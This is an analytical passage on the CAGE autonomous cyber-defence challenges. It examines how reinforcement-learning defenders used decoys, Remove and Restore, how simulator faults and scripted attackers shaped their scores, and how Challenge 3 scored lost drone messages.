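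The data do rule out the simplest version of the explanation. All eight kinds of decoy had the same price, so price can't explain why Agent 2 favored Femitter against B-line and a broader mix against Meander. Those choices followed the effect of each decoy. The winner also faced a price of zero and still planted far fewer decoys, so free decoys did not force every good policy to rely on them. (It spent the steps on Analyse and Remove, which were free as well.)

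The lack of a penalty is more likely to have affected the number of decoys. A defender that planted a decoy in half the steps of a 100-step episode would lose 50 points if each carried the same 1-point penalty as a Restore. That is more than four times Agent 2's average loss to B-line. Even a 0.1-point penalty would add up to 5 points, twice the winner's final lead over Agent 3. A few decoys at the points B-line must pass would probably still be worth planting under either penalty. So the policies probably planted their most useful decoys because they worked, and at least some of the others because they carried no penalty.

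One way to look for the second group is to count decoys placed where they couldn't have helped. B-line never touches the three operational hosts, which account for 12 of the 33 working decoys. Once a defender has identified its opponent as B-line, any decoy it places on those hosts serves no defensive purpose. Kiely and colleagues' charts group actions by type, not by host, so they can't show how often this happened.

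The charts show that decoys made up a larger share of the winner's actions in shorter episodes, while in longer ones it relied more on finding and removing intruders. Kiely and colleagues suggest that the best strategy may change towards the end of an episode. A simpler possibility is that the winner opened every episode the same way, planting most of its decoys at the start, so they made up a larger share of 30 steps than of 100. Since there were only so many useful places for a decoy, this opening would make sense whether or not the scoring penalized decoys.

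Zhong and colleagues' experiment can't settle the question either, because they rewarded the agent for planting decoys during training. It received 5 extra points for deploying them early and lost 2 for redundant ones or for restoring clean machines. The defender did much worse under a weaker set of incentives, with a smaller bonus for early decoys and no penalty for waste. But they changed all five training incentives at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the points for decoys. In another simulator, Yawning Titan, researchers have since tested defenders that lose points for deploying decoys.

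### Would the traps work on a real network?

The Challenge 2 simulator leaves out most of what makes decoys troublesome in practice. The defender puts them on working machines, including the servers the factory depends on. An administrator might hesitate to install extra software on such a server, because the software could interfere with the real services or contain a security flaw. In the simulator, a decoy never disturbs its host, and an exploit against it always fails.

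Decoys can be separate hosts instead of running on production machines. In the simulation used for *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), the defender can add decoy hosts to any subnet or remove them. This avoids the interference, but someone still has to run the extra machines.

Challenge 2 also leaves out the resources needed to keep decoys running. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) proposes to judge deception by how much effort it draws from the attacker for each unit of the defender's resources, which include storage, computation, electricity, analysts' time and risk. In Challenge 2, the only resource counted is the step spent planting the decoy.

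The third problem is that B-line and Meander never check whether a service is fake, and neither learns from one episode to the next. Zhong and colleagues match their decoys to the services each host plausibly runs so that an intruder won't notice anything odd, but doing so can't earn any points against these attackers. In Challenge 4, by contrast, the standard attacker checks for deception about a quarter of the time when choosing its next action on a host it has scanned, according to Rice and colleagues.

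Kiely and colleagues are right that decoys are an effective countermeasure in the game they analyzed, but it's unclear how effective they would be outside it. Their argument relies on each decoy taking one defender step and using up at least two attacker steps, and that ratio comes from the simulator. Real decoys do waste intruders' time, so a similar effect is plausible on a working network, but the competition didn't measure how large it would be. The effect would also shrink as attackers learned the defender's habits. An attacker who knew that this defender always put a fake FTP server on enterprise server 2 could skip FTP there and go straight to SSH.

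## Free removals and costly restores: the winner of Challenge 2

The winner of Challenge 2 planted fewer decoys than the entries just behind it. More than half of its actions were Removes, which carry no penalty, and almost all of them were used where there was no intruder to remove. Against real intruders it relied on Restore, which loses a point each time, often on machines where Remove would apparently have been enough. The lack of a penalty easily explains why training didn't eliminate the useless Removes, but the Restores are harder to explain because they lost the defender points.

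### The winner's policy

Kiely and colleagues number the entries instead of naming them, but the scores of the winning entry, Agent 1, match those of Team CardiffUni. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (Le and Stadler, 2025) reproduces the team's six leaderboard averages against the active attackers, and all six fall inside Agent 1's confidence intervals. No other entry's interval includes −5.64, CardiffUni's average in the 30-step trial against Meander. The last column of the table gives the scores of Le and Stadler's own defender, BF-PPO.

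| Trial | CardiffUni's leaderboard average | Agent 1's 95 percent interval | BF-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line, 30 steps | −3.41 | −3.57 to −3.36 | −3.42 |
| B-line, 50 steps | −6.41 | −6.56 to −6.25 | −6.24 |
| B-line, 100 steps | −13.76 | −14.01 to −13.51 | −12.82 |
| Meander, 30 steps | −5.64 | −5.72 to −5.56 | −4.22 |
| Meander, 50 steps | −8.69 | −8.82 to −8.56 | −6.92 |
| Meander, 100 steps | −16.60 | −16.84 to −16.35 | −11.56 |

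Kiely and colleagues label Agent 1 as hierarchical PPO, the same design as Mindrake's entries, with an added heuristic or rules-based part. The label doesn't specify which decisions CardiffUni wrote as rules. The rules might fix the opening moves or the choice of decoy on each host, or only identify the attacker.

The charts of its actions don't show whether its use of decoys was hand-written or learned. Agent 1 used relatively more decoys in short episodes, which fits a fixed opening, and it favored the Femitter decoy, which fits a fixed choice of decoys, but a neural network could have learned both patterns. The difference matters because a hand-written rule reflects its author's judgment, so it is poor evidence of what agents learn from the penalties.

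CardiffUni's policy could also be improved by more than one would expect from the results of Hammar and colleagues' planner. BF-PPO lost 45.2 points over the six trials, while CardiffUni lost 54.5, and almost 90 percent of the improvement came against Meander. BF-PPO keeps a set of guesses about the hidden state of the network. After each step, it tries its last action on those guesses in a copy of the simulator and keeps the ones that produce the observation it received. It then picks one at random and passes it to a neural network trained with PPO.

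The comparison somewhat favors BF-PPO, because Le and Stadler trained a separate policy for each attacker, while CardiffUni's entry had to identify which attacker it faced. Le and Stadler also tested BF-PPO on only 100 episodes per trial. But chance doesn't explain the 5-point gap at 100 steps against Meander, which is about ten times the sampling error.

### Removes with nothing to remove

Claypoole and colleagues compared the defenders' actions with the state of every host across 9,000 evaluation episodes. About 56 percent of CardiffUni's actions were Removes. Only about one Remove in 215, or 0.26 percent of all its actions, was used on a host where the attacker had user-level access, the only situation where Remove can work. The rest were used on clean machines or on machines that the attacker already fully controlled.

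The official evaluation also used 9,000 episodes. If Claypoole and colleagues used the same ones, a third of the steps had no active attacker, so no Remove could have succeeded in them. Including those steps would make the hit rate look worse than it was, but not by enough to matter. Even if the defender used Remove at every step of the episodes without an attacker, only about one in 87 of its Removes in the other episodes had a suitable target. Over 6,000 attacked episodes, there would have been about 1,400 Removes with a suitable target, or about one for every four episodes.

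Kiely and colleagues describe Agent 1's strategy as analyzing hosts and removing the attacker before it could escalate its privileges. The counts make it very unlikely that the agent did this mainly with the Remove action. One well-aimed Remove every four episodes can't contain attackers that keep trying to break in, so the agent must have evicted them mostly with Restore.

### Why training keeps a useless action

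In a quiet step, using Remove on a clean machine does not change the attacker's position or lose any points, so training does not favor Sleep over Remove. A policy that happens to settle on Remove early in training can keep using it.

This explains how useless Removes can persist, but not why there were so many. Only 13 of the 145 actions are Removes, so a defender choosing actions at random would pick one about 9 percent of the time. Something probably favored Remove over the other harmless actions.

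It may have been a good guess. According to the Alan Turing Institute guide, the defender fails to see about 5 percent of most kinds of exploit, and Emerson and colleagues report that a fault in the released code hid many more on certain hosts. A defender that regularly uses Remove on the attacker's likely entry points will sometimes evict an intruder it never saw. Using Remove in the same step as the exploit wouldn't help, though, because the defender's action takes effect first in Le and Stadler's model. There would be no intruder to remove yet, and the exploit would then succeed.

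If one such Remove in 215 works and saves 2 points, each Remove saves about 0.01 points on average. Sleep saves none, so guessing is still the better choice. But CardiffUni's score in the 100-step trial against B-line varied by about 4 points from one episode to the next, so training might not detect such a small advantage.

Remove also changes what the defender sees. According to the guide, a host's four bits show a particular pattern after the defender has used Remove on it, whether or not the action worked. The released simulator also reported every Remove as successful. A policy without memory could use this pattern to tell which machines it has already dealt with. CardiffUni may also have dropped Sleep and Monitor from the list of actions before training. If so, the policy would have needed another action when there was nothing to respond to, and Remove would have been a harmless choice.

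One test would be to replace each of the trained policy's Removes on a clean machine with Sleep and run the evaluation again. If the score didn't change, the Removes served no purpose. If it fell, the researchers could repeat the test with the Remove pattern written into the observation by hand, to see whether the score depended on the action itself or only on the record it left in the observation.

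Using Remove as filler is harmless in the simulator, but it might not be on a working network. Remove ends the attacker's processes on a machine, and a real defender that did this in more than half of all steps would sometimes end a legitimate process by mistake. The simulated action never does, so a policy can't learn to avoid this mistake in training.

The trials with no active attacker couldn't reveal this behavior either, because only Restore loses points there. A perfect score of zero in those trials shows that a defender could ignore false alarms when deciding whether to reset a machine, but not whether it chose well between Remove and Restore against a real intruder.

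### Would Remove have been enough?

Claypoole and colleagues also found what looks like the opposite error. The defender used about 65 to 70 percent of its Restores on hosts where the attacker had only user-level access. They argue that it could have used Remove instead and avoided the 1-point penalty.

If so, it is strange that training didn't correct the mistake. A needless Restore loses a full point in the same step, while a wasted Remove loses nothing, and this reward gives few signals clearer than that. The savings could also be large. If half of the 54.5 points CardiffUni lost came from Restores, and two thirds of those were needless, switching to Remove would save about 18 points, or twice BF-PPO's improvement.

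The policy could still have settled on Restore early in training and then rarely tried Remove against a visible intruder. But the Alan Turing Institute guide gives two reasons why Remove may not have been good enough.

Remove fails if the exploited service runs under the account "root" or "SYSTEM", which already has full rights. The guide lists the account for each service. Le and Stadler's model makes a similar distinction but differs from the guide on some hosts. The table shows whether Remove would undo the exploit that the attacker tries first on each host.

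| Host | Attacker's first exploit | According to the guide's accounts | According to Le and Stadler |
|---|---|---|---|
| User1 | FTP server | No | Yes |
| User2 | Windows file sharing | No | This exploit gives no access, and Remove fails against the next one |
| User3 and User4 | Mail server | No | No |
| Enterprise server 0 | SSH | No | No |
| Enterprise server 1 | Secure web server | Yes | Yes |
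| Enterprise server 2 | SSH | Yes | No |
| Operational hosts and operational server | SSH | No | No |

The sources agree that Remove works on enterprise server 1 but not on enterprise server 0 or any of the four operational machines. On most of the network, therefore, a defender that responded to the attacker's preferred exploit with Remove would waste the step.

How far this justifies the Restores depends on what Claypoole and colleagues counted as user-level access. They group exploits that grant privileged access immediately separately. If that group includes every break-in through a root account, Remove could have worked on the hosts they call user-level. Le and Stadler's model gives a machine entered through a root account a separate state until the attacker escalates. If Claypoole and colleagues counted such machines as user-level, many of the supposedly needless Restores were the only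 way to evict the attacker.

The defender has a problem under either definition because it can't see which account the attacker is using. In Le and Stadler's model, until the attacker escalates, even Analyse gives the same result whether or not Remove can undo the break-in. Claypoole and colleagues could judge each Restore knowing the host's full state, but the policy had to choose one response for all the cases it couldn't tell apart.

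### Which action wins when both sides act at once

The other reason is timing. The guide lists what happens when the attacker and defender act on the same host in the same step.

| Attacker's action | Defender's action | Which one takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate | Remove | Escalate |
| Escalate | Restore | Restore |
| Exploit | Restore | Exploit |
| Exploit | Decoy | Exploit |

B-line takes the shortest route, so it escalates in the step right after a successful exploit, which is also the first step in which the defender can respond. According to the guide's rules, a Remove in that step always comes too late, but a Restore comes just in time. Meander prefers scanning to escalating, so it sometimes leaves a longer gap in which a Remove could work.

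Le and Stadler describe the timing differently. In their model, built from the documentation, the source code and their own experiments, the defender's action always takes effect before the attacker's. This order would produce three of the guide's four rules. A Restore clears the machine before the attacker can escalate, but it can't stop an exploit that comes after it. A decoy planted after the attacker's scan isn't on the attacker's list of targets.

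The exception is Remove against Escalate. If the defender acts first, Remove ends the user-level access and the attacker has nothing left to escalate, so Remove should win. The guide's rule may be based on Removes that failed because of root accounts but were attributed to timing. The guide states its rules "to the best of our knowledge". An experiment could settle the matter if the attacker entered a host through an ordinary account and then escalated in the same step as the defender used Remove.

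### Restore as insurance

Suppose B-line has just broken into enterprise server 1 and the defender has seen the exploit. If the defender restores the server at once, it loses 1 point and the intruder is gone. If it tries Remove and this works, it loses nothing. If Remove fails, the attacker has full control at the end of the step, which loses 1 point, and the defender loses another point when it restores the server in the next step. (Le and Stadler's model also penalizes user-level access, unlike Kiely and colleagues' formula, but this doesn't change the sum.)

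Let *p* be the probability that Remove works. Trying it first loses 2 × (1 − *p*) points on average and restoring at once loses 1, so Restore is better if *p* is less than one half. Restoring at once saves a point if the guide is right about timing, since *p* is then zero against B-line, but it wastes a point if Le and Stadler are right, since *p* is then 1 on this server.

The sum leaves out two effects. A failed Remove gives the attacker another step to advance towards the operational server, which makes Restore more attractive. But in both Le and Stadler's model and Hammar and colleagues' model, Restore deletes any decoys on the host, and the defender then has to use more steps to replace them.

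That 65 to 70 percent of Restores hit hosts where the attacker had only user-level access is therefore weak evidence of overuse. A defender that restored every machine as soon as it saw a real break-in would also produce a high figure, because it would act before the attacker could escalate. Some of the Restores were probably wasteful, especially against Meander, where the attacker is slower to escalate and BF-PPO scored much better. Rerunning CardiffUni's policy with each of these Restores replaced by a Remove would show how many were wasteful.

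### One price for every machine

The penalty for Restore is the same no matter how many people need the machine. The simulator also resets every machine in a single step, regardless of how much software and data it holds.

The model by Hammar and colleagues represents users as clients who arrive, request services and leave. Their number affects the network activity the defender observes, so they can make an intruder harder to spot. But their number doesn't appear in the reward, so the defender loses nothing extra for interrupting them.

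The earlier calculation shows how this affects the choice between Remove and Restore. Let *c* be the penalty for each step the attacker fully controls a machine, and *m* the penalty for restoring it. Trying Remove first loses (1 − *p*) × (*c* + *m*) on average, and restoring at once loses *m*. Remove is the better first response if *p* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *m*). The first two rows of the table use the official penalties, and the last two use invented penalties based on how many people need the machine.

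| Machine | Penalty per step under attack | Penalty for Restore | Try Remove first if its chance of working is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise server, official penalties | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| User host, official penalties | 0.1 | 1 | 9% |
| Busy enterprise server, invented price | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Idle user host, invented price | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |

Under the official penalties, the defender should reset servers quickly and wait longer before resetting user hosts. Under the invented penalties, it should wait longer before resetting the busy server and reset the idle machine quickly. Raising the flat penalty wouldn't produce the second pattern, because it would discourage Restores on idle laptops as well as on busy servers. The penalty has to depend on who is using the machine, and Challenge 4 moved in that direction by penalizing interruptions to users' work.

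## Simulator faults and predictable attackers in Challenge 2

Challenge 2 entrants trained their defenders in a simulator that had software faults, against two attackers that followed fixed scripts, on a network that stayed the same in every episode. A policy could raise its score by learning any of these. There is much better evidence that submitted policies learned the attackers' scripts and the network than that they learned the faults.

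Foley and colleagues and Wolk and colleagues both described their entries in detail, and neither account mentions using a software fault. The published analyses don't show any submitted policy using one either. For each fault below, it is only possible that some defender came to rely on it.

### What was wrong with the code

Emerson and colleagues describe the first five faults in the table in their paper and repository. According to Bates and colleagues, the organizers repaired the last two in August 2022, after the deadline. The last column gives the behavior each fault would favor, whether or not any challenge entry showed it.

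| Intended rule | What the code did | Behavior this would favor |
|---|---|---|
| Every machine under the attacker's full control carries a penalty | Only some kinds of exploit reliably triggered the penalty | Tolerating intrusions that came through the other kinds |
| Remove reports whether it worked | It always reported success | Ignoring the report, and using Restore when eviction matters |
| Vsftpd is a fake FTP server, which attackers try first | It registered as an Apache decoy, which they rank lower | Planting it less, especially on User3 and User4 |
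| The simulator can clear a decoy from a host | Femitter decoys stayed for good | Planting Femitter once and restoring the host freely |
| The defender sees about 95 percent of most kinds of exploit | It saw far fewer on certain hosts | Acting on those hosts without waiting for an alert |
| An exploit works on any host with the matching service | One exploit failed on User3 and User4 | Giving those two hosts less attention |
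| The first observation shows only real scans | It showed a scan on every host | Starting a fixed opening when this pattern appears |

The missing penalty changes the score directly, but it can't have been common on B-line's usual route. Once B-line was established, the organizers' sleeping defender lost 13.08 points a step, close to the 13.1 that the formula predicts. If one of the three server penalties had failed in even a tenth of the episodes, the loss would have been 13.0. A missing 0.1-point penalty on a user host would be much harder to detect. The check also covers only the exploits that B-line uses when no decoy interferes, so a defender that planted decoys could have encountered the fault more often.

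The false report from Remove may have hurt Mindrake, one of the leading teams. The standard observation leaves the report out, but Mindrake's two B-line specialists had an extra input for whether their last action had succeeded. Foley and colleagues illustrate its value with a failed Remove, after which the defender has to change its plan. If this input came from the simulator's own report, it was wrong when Remove failed.

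The specialists did use the input. When Foley and colleagues hid it, the two specialists' average losses over 100 steps rose to 30.42 and 40.6 points, two to three times the normal level. The input presumably gave them information about other actions, such as a Restore that failed at random.

The mislabelled decoy left the defender without a decoy on User3 or User4 that would reliably distract the attacker from the real mail server. Remove didn't work on those hosts either, so Restore was the only option left. But the failing exploit slowed the attacker on those hosts, so the two faults partly offset each other. On enterprise server 0 and the operational machines, the wrong label did little harm because the attacker still ranked Apache above the real SSH service.

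Of the simulator faults, the permanent Femitter decoy seems the most likely to have shaped a leading strategy. The top two entries both favored Femitter, and the defender would not have to replant a decoy that survived a Restore.

But a simpler explanation is that Femitter is the best decoy on all three hosts where it works, so a good policy would favor it even in a simulator without the fault. A policy that had learned that Femitter was permanent would also need to plant it only three times per episode, once on each host, whereas Agent 2 planted it many times against B-line.

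The winner's preference for Femitter came from a greedy rule rather than from training. According to Bates and colleagues, plain PPO chose decoys badly, for example by planting the same one twice on a host. The final version of CardiffUni's defender therefore used a rule that picks the most effective decoy for each host. That rule is probably the rules-based part that Kiely and colleagues mention.

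Wolk and colleagues' data make it less likely that hidden intrusions explain why the winner, CardiffUni, used Remove so often on machines with no visible intruder. Their six entries, also from the Challenge 2 simulator, used Remove on clean machines between 0 and 6.3 times per 100-step game, while CardiffUni's policy chose Remove in more than half of all steps. If the fault had strongly rewarded speculative Removes, the second-placed entry should have learned to make them often too, but it used Remove on clean machines only 1.4 times per game.

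Bates and colleagues suspect something similar in Challenge 1, where some teams trained with curiosity, an extra reward for reaching states that the program can't yet predict. They found no benefit from curiosity in the repaired Challenge 2 simulator, and suggest that it may have helped earlier by uncovering unorthodox strategies that exploited bugs. They don't identify a specific bug or policy.

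### What the August 2022 repairs cost the winner

Bates and colleagues retrained the winning defender on the simulator with the two August repairs. The table compares its new averages with those on the official leaderboard.

| Trial | Competition version | After the repairs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line, 30 steps | −3.47 | −4.23 | −0.76 |
| B-line, 50 steps | −6.41 | −7.60 | −1.19 |
| B-line, 100 steps | −13.76 | −15.99 | −2.23 |
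| Meander, 30 steps | −5.64 | −5.62 | +0.02 |
| Meander, 50 steps | −8.69 | −8.89 | −0.20 |
| Meander, 100 steps | −16.60 | −17.00 | −0.40 |
| Total | −54.6 | −59.3 | −4.8 |

(Le and Stadler give −3.41 for the first trial, but −3.47 fits the official total of −54.57.)

Bates and colleagues also retrained the defender in the competition version to rule out a problem with their own training, and they reproduced the published scores. The extra loss therefore seems to come from the repairs.

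The two small repairs lowered CardiffUni's score by about twice its winning lead over second place. With −59.3 points, CardiffUni would have finished sixth if no other entry's score had changed. The other scores would surely have changed too, so this doesn't show that the wrong team won. But the drop is larger than the gap of about 4 points between first and sixth place, so the order of the top six depends on the version of the code. The tenth-placed entry was almost 19 points behind the winner, so repairs of this size probably wouldn't have brought it to the top.

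The drop is poor evidence that the winner had exploited the faults. An exploit that fails on User3 and User4 holds up B-line whenever its route goes through either host, whatever the defender does. Repairing it makes the attacker stronger, and a policy that had never relied on the fault would lose points as well. (It is less clear why Meander, which attacks every user host, gained so little.)

The retrained policy could adapt to the repaired simulator, so its lower score mostly reflects how much harder the game became. Testing whether the submitted policy relied on the faults would require running it unchanged in the repaired simulator and comparing its score with the retrained policy's. If the submitted policy did worse, it had learned behavior that suited the faults.

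Bates and colleagues didn't report such a test. Emerson and colleagues repaired a longer list of faults, but they didn't report scores for the 2022 entries either. They suggested a new leaderboard as future work.

Researchers still use the old scores, as Le and Stadler did in 2025 to judge BF-PPO. If they ran BF-PPO on a repaired version of the simulator, it faced a stronger B-line than CardiffUni did, so the comparison understates BF-PPO's advantage by roughly 4 points.

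### The test of MiniCAGE

Emerson and colleagues also wrote MiniCAGE, a simplified version of the Challenge 2 simulator. On a single processor, it ran 100 games in parallel about 950 times as fast as the original. To check that it behaved like the original, they ran three simple defenders against B-line and Meander in both simulators, with 500 episodes of 100 steps for each pair of defender and attacker. One defender did nothing, one reacted with Restore and one reacted with decoys. The two simulators' scores had a correlation of 1.00 and all agreed to within the standard error.

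The close match suggests that MiniCAGE moves the attackers through the network at about the right speed and applies the main penalties correctly. If MiniCAGE also lacks the original's faults, those faults made little difference to these six pairs.

But the three defenders follow fixed rules, so they can't learn to use a fault. Emerson and colleagues write that the defenders together explore every state and action. That seems implausible, because none of them appears to use Remove, so a fault in what Remove reports couldn't affect their scores. MiniCAGE also has only one decoy action per host, which automatically plants the strongest decoy. Defenders therefore don't choose between decoys, which is where the wrong label on Vsftpd would matter most.

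The correlation also can't detect small differences that affected the ranking. Against B-line in 100 steps, the organizers' sleeping and restoring defenders are about 950 points apart, so one pair of scores could change by 5 points and the correlation would still round to 1.00. Among the leading entries, 5 points decided several places. Agreement to within the standard error is better evidence, but it comes from defenders that played very differently from the leaders.

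MiniCAGE is fast, so training many new defenders with and without a given fault would take little time. Comparing them would show which faults a policy learns to use, which can't be determined from the six pairs.

### What the attackers always do

The attacker's permanent hold on User0 is deliberate. Foley and colleagues explain that it prevents trivial defenses, presumably ones that evict the attacker at the start and win. A policy can learn not to waste steps on User0, but the published counts don't show how the entries treated it.

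Wolk and colleagues counted actions on hosts that the attacker can never reach. Their second-place entry wasted 4.7 actions per 100-step game this way, and their tenth-place entry wasted 11. This surprised them because the attacker always ignores these hosts, but the wasted actions carry no penalty.

The attackers' scripts are also highly regular. B-line follows its short routes. Meander ranks its possible actions in a fixed order: Impact, scanning a subnet, scanning a host, escalating, and exploiting. According to the Alan Turing Institute guide, Meander breaks ties by taking the action that became available first, so if it scans User1 before the other hosts, it also attacks User1 first.

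Foley and colleagues write that their Mindrake design, with a specialist for each of the two attackers, was "developed specifically to exploit this" regularity. They recorded and diagrammed each attacker's actions and results at every step. They found that an attacker needs at least three actions to gain access to a new machine, and that by then B-line and Meander have behaved differently enough to tell apart. The controllers built on this finding improved the defender's results by 11.7 percent against Meander, but by only 1 percent against B-line.

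Mindrake was solving the problem the organizers had set. The organizers had published both attackers, and Wolk and colleagues list defending without knowing which one is present as one of the competition's two main difficulties. The design is weak because it allows for only these two attackers. Mindrake's hand-written rule classifies any attacker that doesn't scan like Meander as B-line or as no attacker at all. The B-line specialists lost heavily to Meander, so a new attacker put in the wrong category could do a lot of damage.

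Wolk and colleagues report, more surprisingly, that Meander also keeps a list of the hosts it has exploited and never exploits them again, even after the defender has evicted it. Eviction is therefore much more valuable against Meander than against an attacker that comes back. Meander can retry a host only if its latest exploit there failed, as happens when it hits a decoy.

This would fit the winner's lead over Agent 2 against Meander, but it isn't evidence that the winner had learned the habit.

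Wolk and colleagues then changed that attacker behavior and retested their six submitted entries. Their new attacker, RandomMeander, picks from all known hosts, including those it has lost and those it still holds. The table gives average scores over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

| Defender | Meander | RandomMeander | Change in losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Sleep | −972.4 | −794.0 | −18% |
| Restore on alert | −192.6 | −175.2 | −9% |
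| 2nd place (Multi-Ensemble) | −19.5 | −26.8 | +38% |
| 6th place (Ensemble) | −19.8 | −26.3 | +33% |
| 8th place (Transfer Learning) | −18.2 | −24.7 | +35% |
| 9th place (Transfer Learning + Embedding) | −24.3 | −27.0 | +11% |
| 10th place (Tuned PPO) | −22.8 | −37.5 | +65% |
| 14th place (HPPO) | −57.9 | −42.1 | −27% |

RandomMeander is a less efficient attacker than Meander because it wastes steps on machines it already controls. Both simple defenders lost less to RandomMeander, but five of the six trained defenders lost more. This is the most direct evidence that submitted policies had adapted to how an attacker was programmed.

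The extra loss doesn't prove that they had learned the rule about lost hosts in particular. RandomMeander also chooses its targets in a less predictable order, and Wolk and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately. An attacker that comes back may also be harder for any defender that regularly evicts it, however the defender learned to do so. Training a new defender against RandomMeander would show how much of the extra loss was avoidable.

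The extra losses were also small in absolute terms, between about 3 and 15 points. All six entries still did far better than the rule that restores on every alert.

### A fixed network and a fixed seed

The hosts and their services never change in Challenge 2. Each bit of the observation describes one particular host, so a policy can learn what to do on enterprise server 1 without learning what kind of machine it is. The greedy decoy rule in CardiffUni's submitted defender is an example of this host-specific behavior, since the best decoy for a host depends on the services running there.

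Wolk and colleagues ran their own entries on three altered networks to find out how much the entries depended on such knowledge. In the first, they swapped the names, operating systems and outgoing routes of four user hosts. In the second, they swapped the names and operating systems of two of the enterprise servers but left the routes unchanged. In the third, they kept the machines the same but let the attacker reach two enterprise servers from each of the four user hosts, instead of only one. The table gives total scores over the six trials.

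| Entry | Original network | User hosts swapped | Servers swapped | Extra routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd place | −57.1 | −140.9 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| 6th place | −58.6 | −147.2 | −183.6 | −74.1 |
| 8th place | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| 9th place | −72.3 | −166.2 | −172.5 | −103.5 |
| 10th place | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |
| 14th place | −120.2 | −176.9 | −255.6 | −117.4 |

(Wolk and colleagues print −166.2 for the second-placed entry on the first altered network, but its six averages add up to −140.9.)

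The networks with swapped machines are the original network under different names. An administrator who could see what each machine ran would defend them the same way. The sleeping and restoring defenders scored within a few percent of their original results on all three networks, so the networks were no harder. But the second-place entry's losses tripled when two servers changed places.

In 100-step games, the second-placed entry's loss to B-line rose from 11.5 to 56.3 points after the swap, and its loss to Meander rose from 19.5 to 45.1. Wolk and colleagues think the decoys the policy had learned to plant probably caused this. Decoys depend on the operating system, so a policy that keeps planting the old ones wastes its steps.

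The ranking among the six entries also changed. The tenth-placed entry came first by more than 36 points when the user hosts were swapped, and the eighth-placed entry won by 33 when the servers were swapped. The second-placed entry kept its lead with the extra routes, but its advantage over the tenth-placed one shrank from 16 points to 3. The original ranking therefore partly reflected how closely each policy fitted the original network. The tests include no results for CardiffUni or Mindrake, so they can't show whether the winner would have stayed ahead.

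A defender should know its own network, and using that knowledge isn't an exploit, but real networks change and their owners' records are often incomplete. Wolk and colleagues consider the swapped machines unlikely in practice, because a defender usually knows some facts about each host. They think an unknown route is much more likely. In that case, four entries did noticeably worse, and their losses rose by about 25 to 43 percent.

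The organizers also used the same random seed, the number that sets the sequence of chance events, for every evaluation. Wolk and colleagues found that the seed affects how the attacker carries out its exploits, and so how well each decoy works. There is no sign that any team tuned its defender to the official seed. In the experience of Wolk and colleagues, their own entries ranked in the same order under other seeds.

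A fixed seed makes the scores look more precise than they are. The official 95 percent interval for the second-placed entry was only ±0.59 points, and it leaves out the variation between seeds. The winner's lead of about 2.5 points is therefore less secure than it appears from the intervals. Challenge 4 has a similar problem. Rice and colleagues estimate a standard error of about 6.3 points for one defender's average over 100 episodes, while only 4.65 points separated the top two entries.

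## Challenge 3: a score based on lost messages between drones

Challenge 3 dropped Challenge 2's list of fixed penalties. The defenders lose points when users' messages fail, and no defender action has a penalty of its own. A defender that cuts users off while fighting the attacker loses points for the messages it stopped, instead of receiving a fixed penalty like the one for Restore in Challenge 2.

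*Canaries and Whistles* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2023) sets out the scoring rule and compares a range of defenders under it. In the scenario, 18 drones provide a temporary communication network for people on the ground. Every drone left the factory with dormant malware that nobody can permanently remove. Each drone runs its own defending program, which has little information about anything beyond its immediate neighbors. When the malware activates on a drone, it removes that drone's defender and takes full control until another drone retakes it.

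### What counts as a failed message

At each step, a simulated user on every drone sends one message to a random recipient in the swarm. The defenders lose 1 point for each message that fails in one of four ways:

- A drone on the route blocks it.
- The attacker intercepts it.
- A drone on the route has no bandwidth left.
- No route connects the sender to the recipient.

An episode lasts up to 500 steps, so the worst possible score is −18 × 500 = −9,000. The official score is the average over 1,000 episodes.

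Under a fifth penalty, if the attacker takes over the whole swarm at step *t*, the defender loses 18 × (500 − *t*) points, as if every later message had failed. A takeover at step 200 therefore loses the defender 5,400 points. Hicks and colleagues print the subtraction in reverse, which would make the penalty a reward, but this must be a slip because they give zero as the highest possible score. Judging by the formula, the episode seems to end at the takeover. If so, the penalty stops a defender from avoiding hundreds of steps of losses by surrendering every drone early.

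Some messages fail without any attack because the drones keep moving and sometimes drift out of range of each other. With the malware switched off, Hicks and colleagues measured an average score of −355.3, equivalent to losing about 4 percent of all messages. The defenders don't control the drones' movements, so no defense could be expected to do much better.

### What a block or a reset costs

The defender's actions can still lose points through what they do to the network.

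| Action | What it does | How it can make messages fail |
|---|---|---|
| RemoveOtherSessions | Ends limited access on the defender's own drone; works 90 percent of the time | It can't |
| RetakeControl | Wins back another drone, even from full control; works 75 percent of the time | Uses 10 units of bandwidth on every drone along the route |
| BlockTraffic | Refuses traffic with a chosen drone until someone lifts the block | Stops users' messages as well as the attacker's |
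| AllowTraffic | Lifts a block | Lets an attacker's traffic through again |
| Sleep | Nothing | It can't |

Each drone can handle 100 units of bandwidth per step, and a user's message takes 1 unit on each drone it passes through. A single RetakeControl usually fits within the spare capacity and causes no message loss. But if ten of them pass through the same drone in one step, they use up all its bandwidth, and users' messages through that drone start to fail. The number of messages lost to a reset therefore depends on how busy the network is.

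Blocking causes message loss more directly. Suppose drone S is at the edge of the swarm, and its only link to the others runs through drone A. In an average step, S's user sends one message and receives one. If A blocks S, both messages fail.

Whether the block is worthwhile depends on what S is doing. The malware can flood a distant drone with traffic, using up all its bandwidth. Suppose S floods drone D, and five messages per step between other users depend on D. The malware can also intercept messages silently, but at the edge of the swarm it would catch only the two that belong to S's own user.

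| What S is doing | Messages lost per step without the block | Messages lost per step with the block |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding drone D | 5 | 2 |
| Intercepting its own user's messages | 2 | 2 |
| Nothing, because the alarm was false | 0 | 2 |

Blocking S saves three messages per step if S is flooding D and loses two if S is clean. If those are the only possibilities, A should block S when the chance of a flood is above 40 percent. For a drone in the middle of the swarm, the threshold could be much higher, because blocking it might also cut off messages that other users send through it. The score counts the users who lose service, so nobody had to estimate in advance how important each drone is.

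The score also depends on how long the flood and the block last. The malware has about a 10 percent chance of changing its strategy each turn, so a flood might last ten steps, and blocking it would save 30 messages. If another drone then retakes S but A leaves the block in place for 100 more steps, the users lose 200 messages. The defender ends up 170 points worse off than if it had done nothing, even though blocking was right at first.

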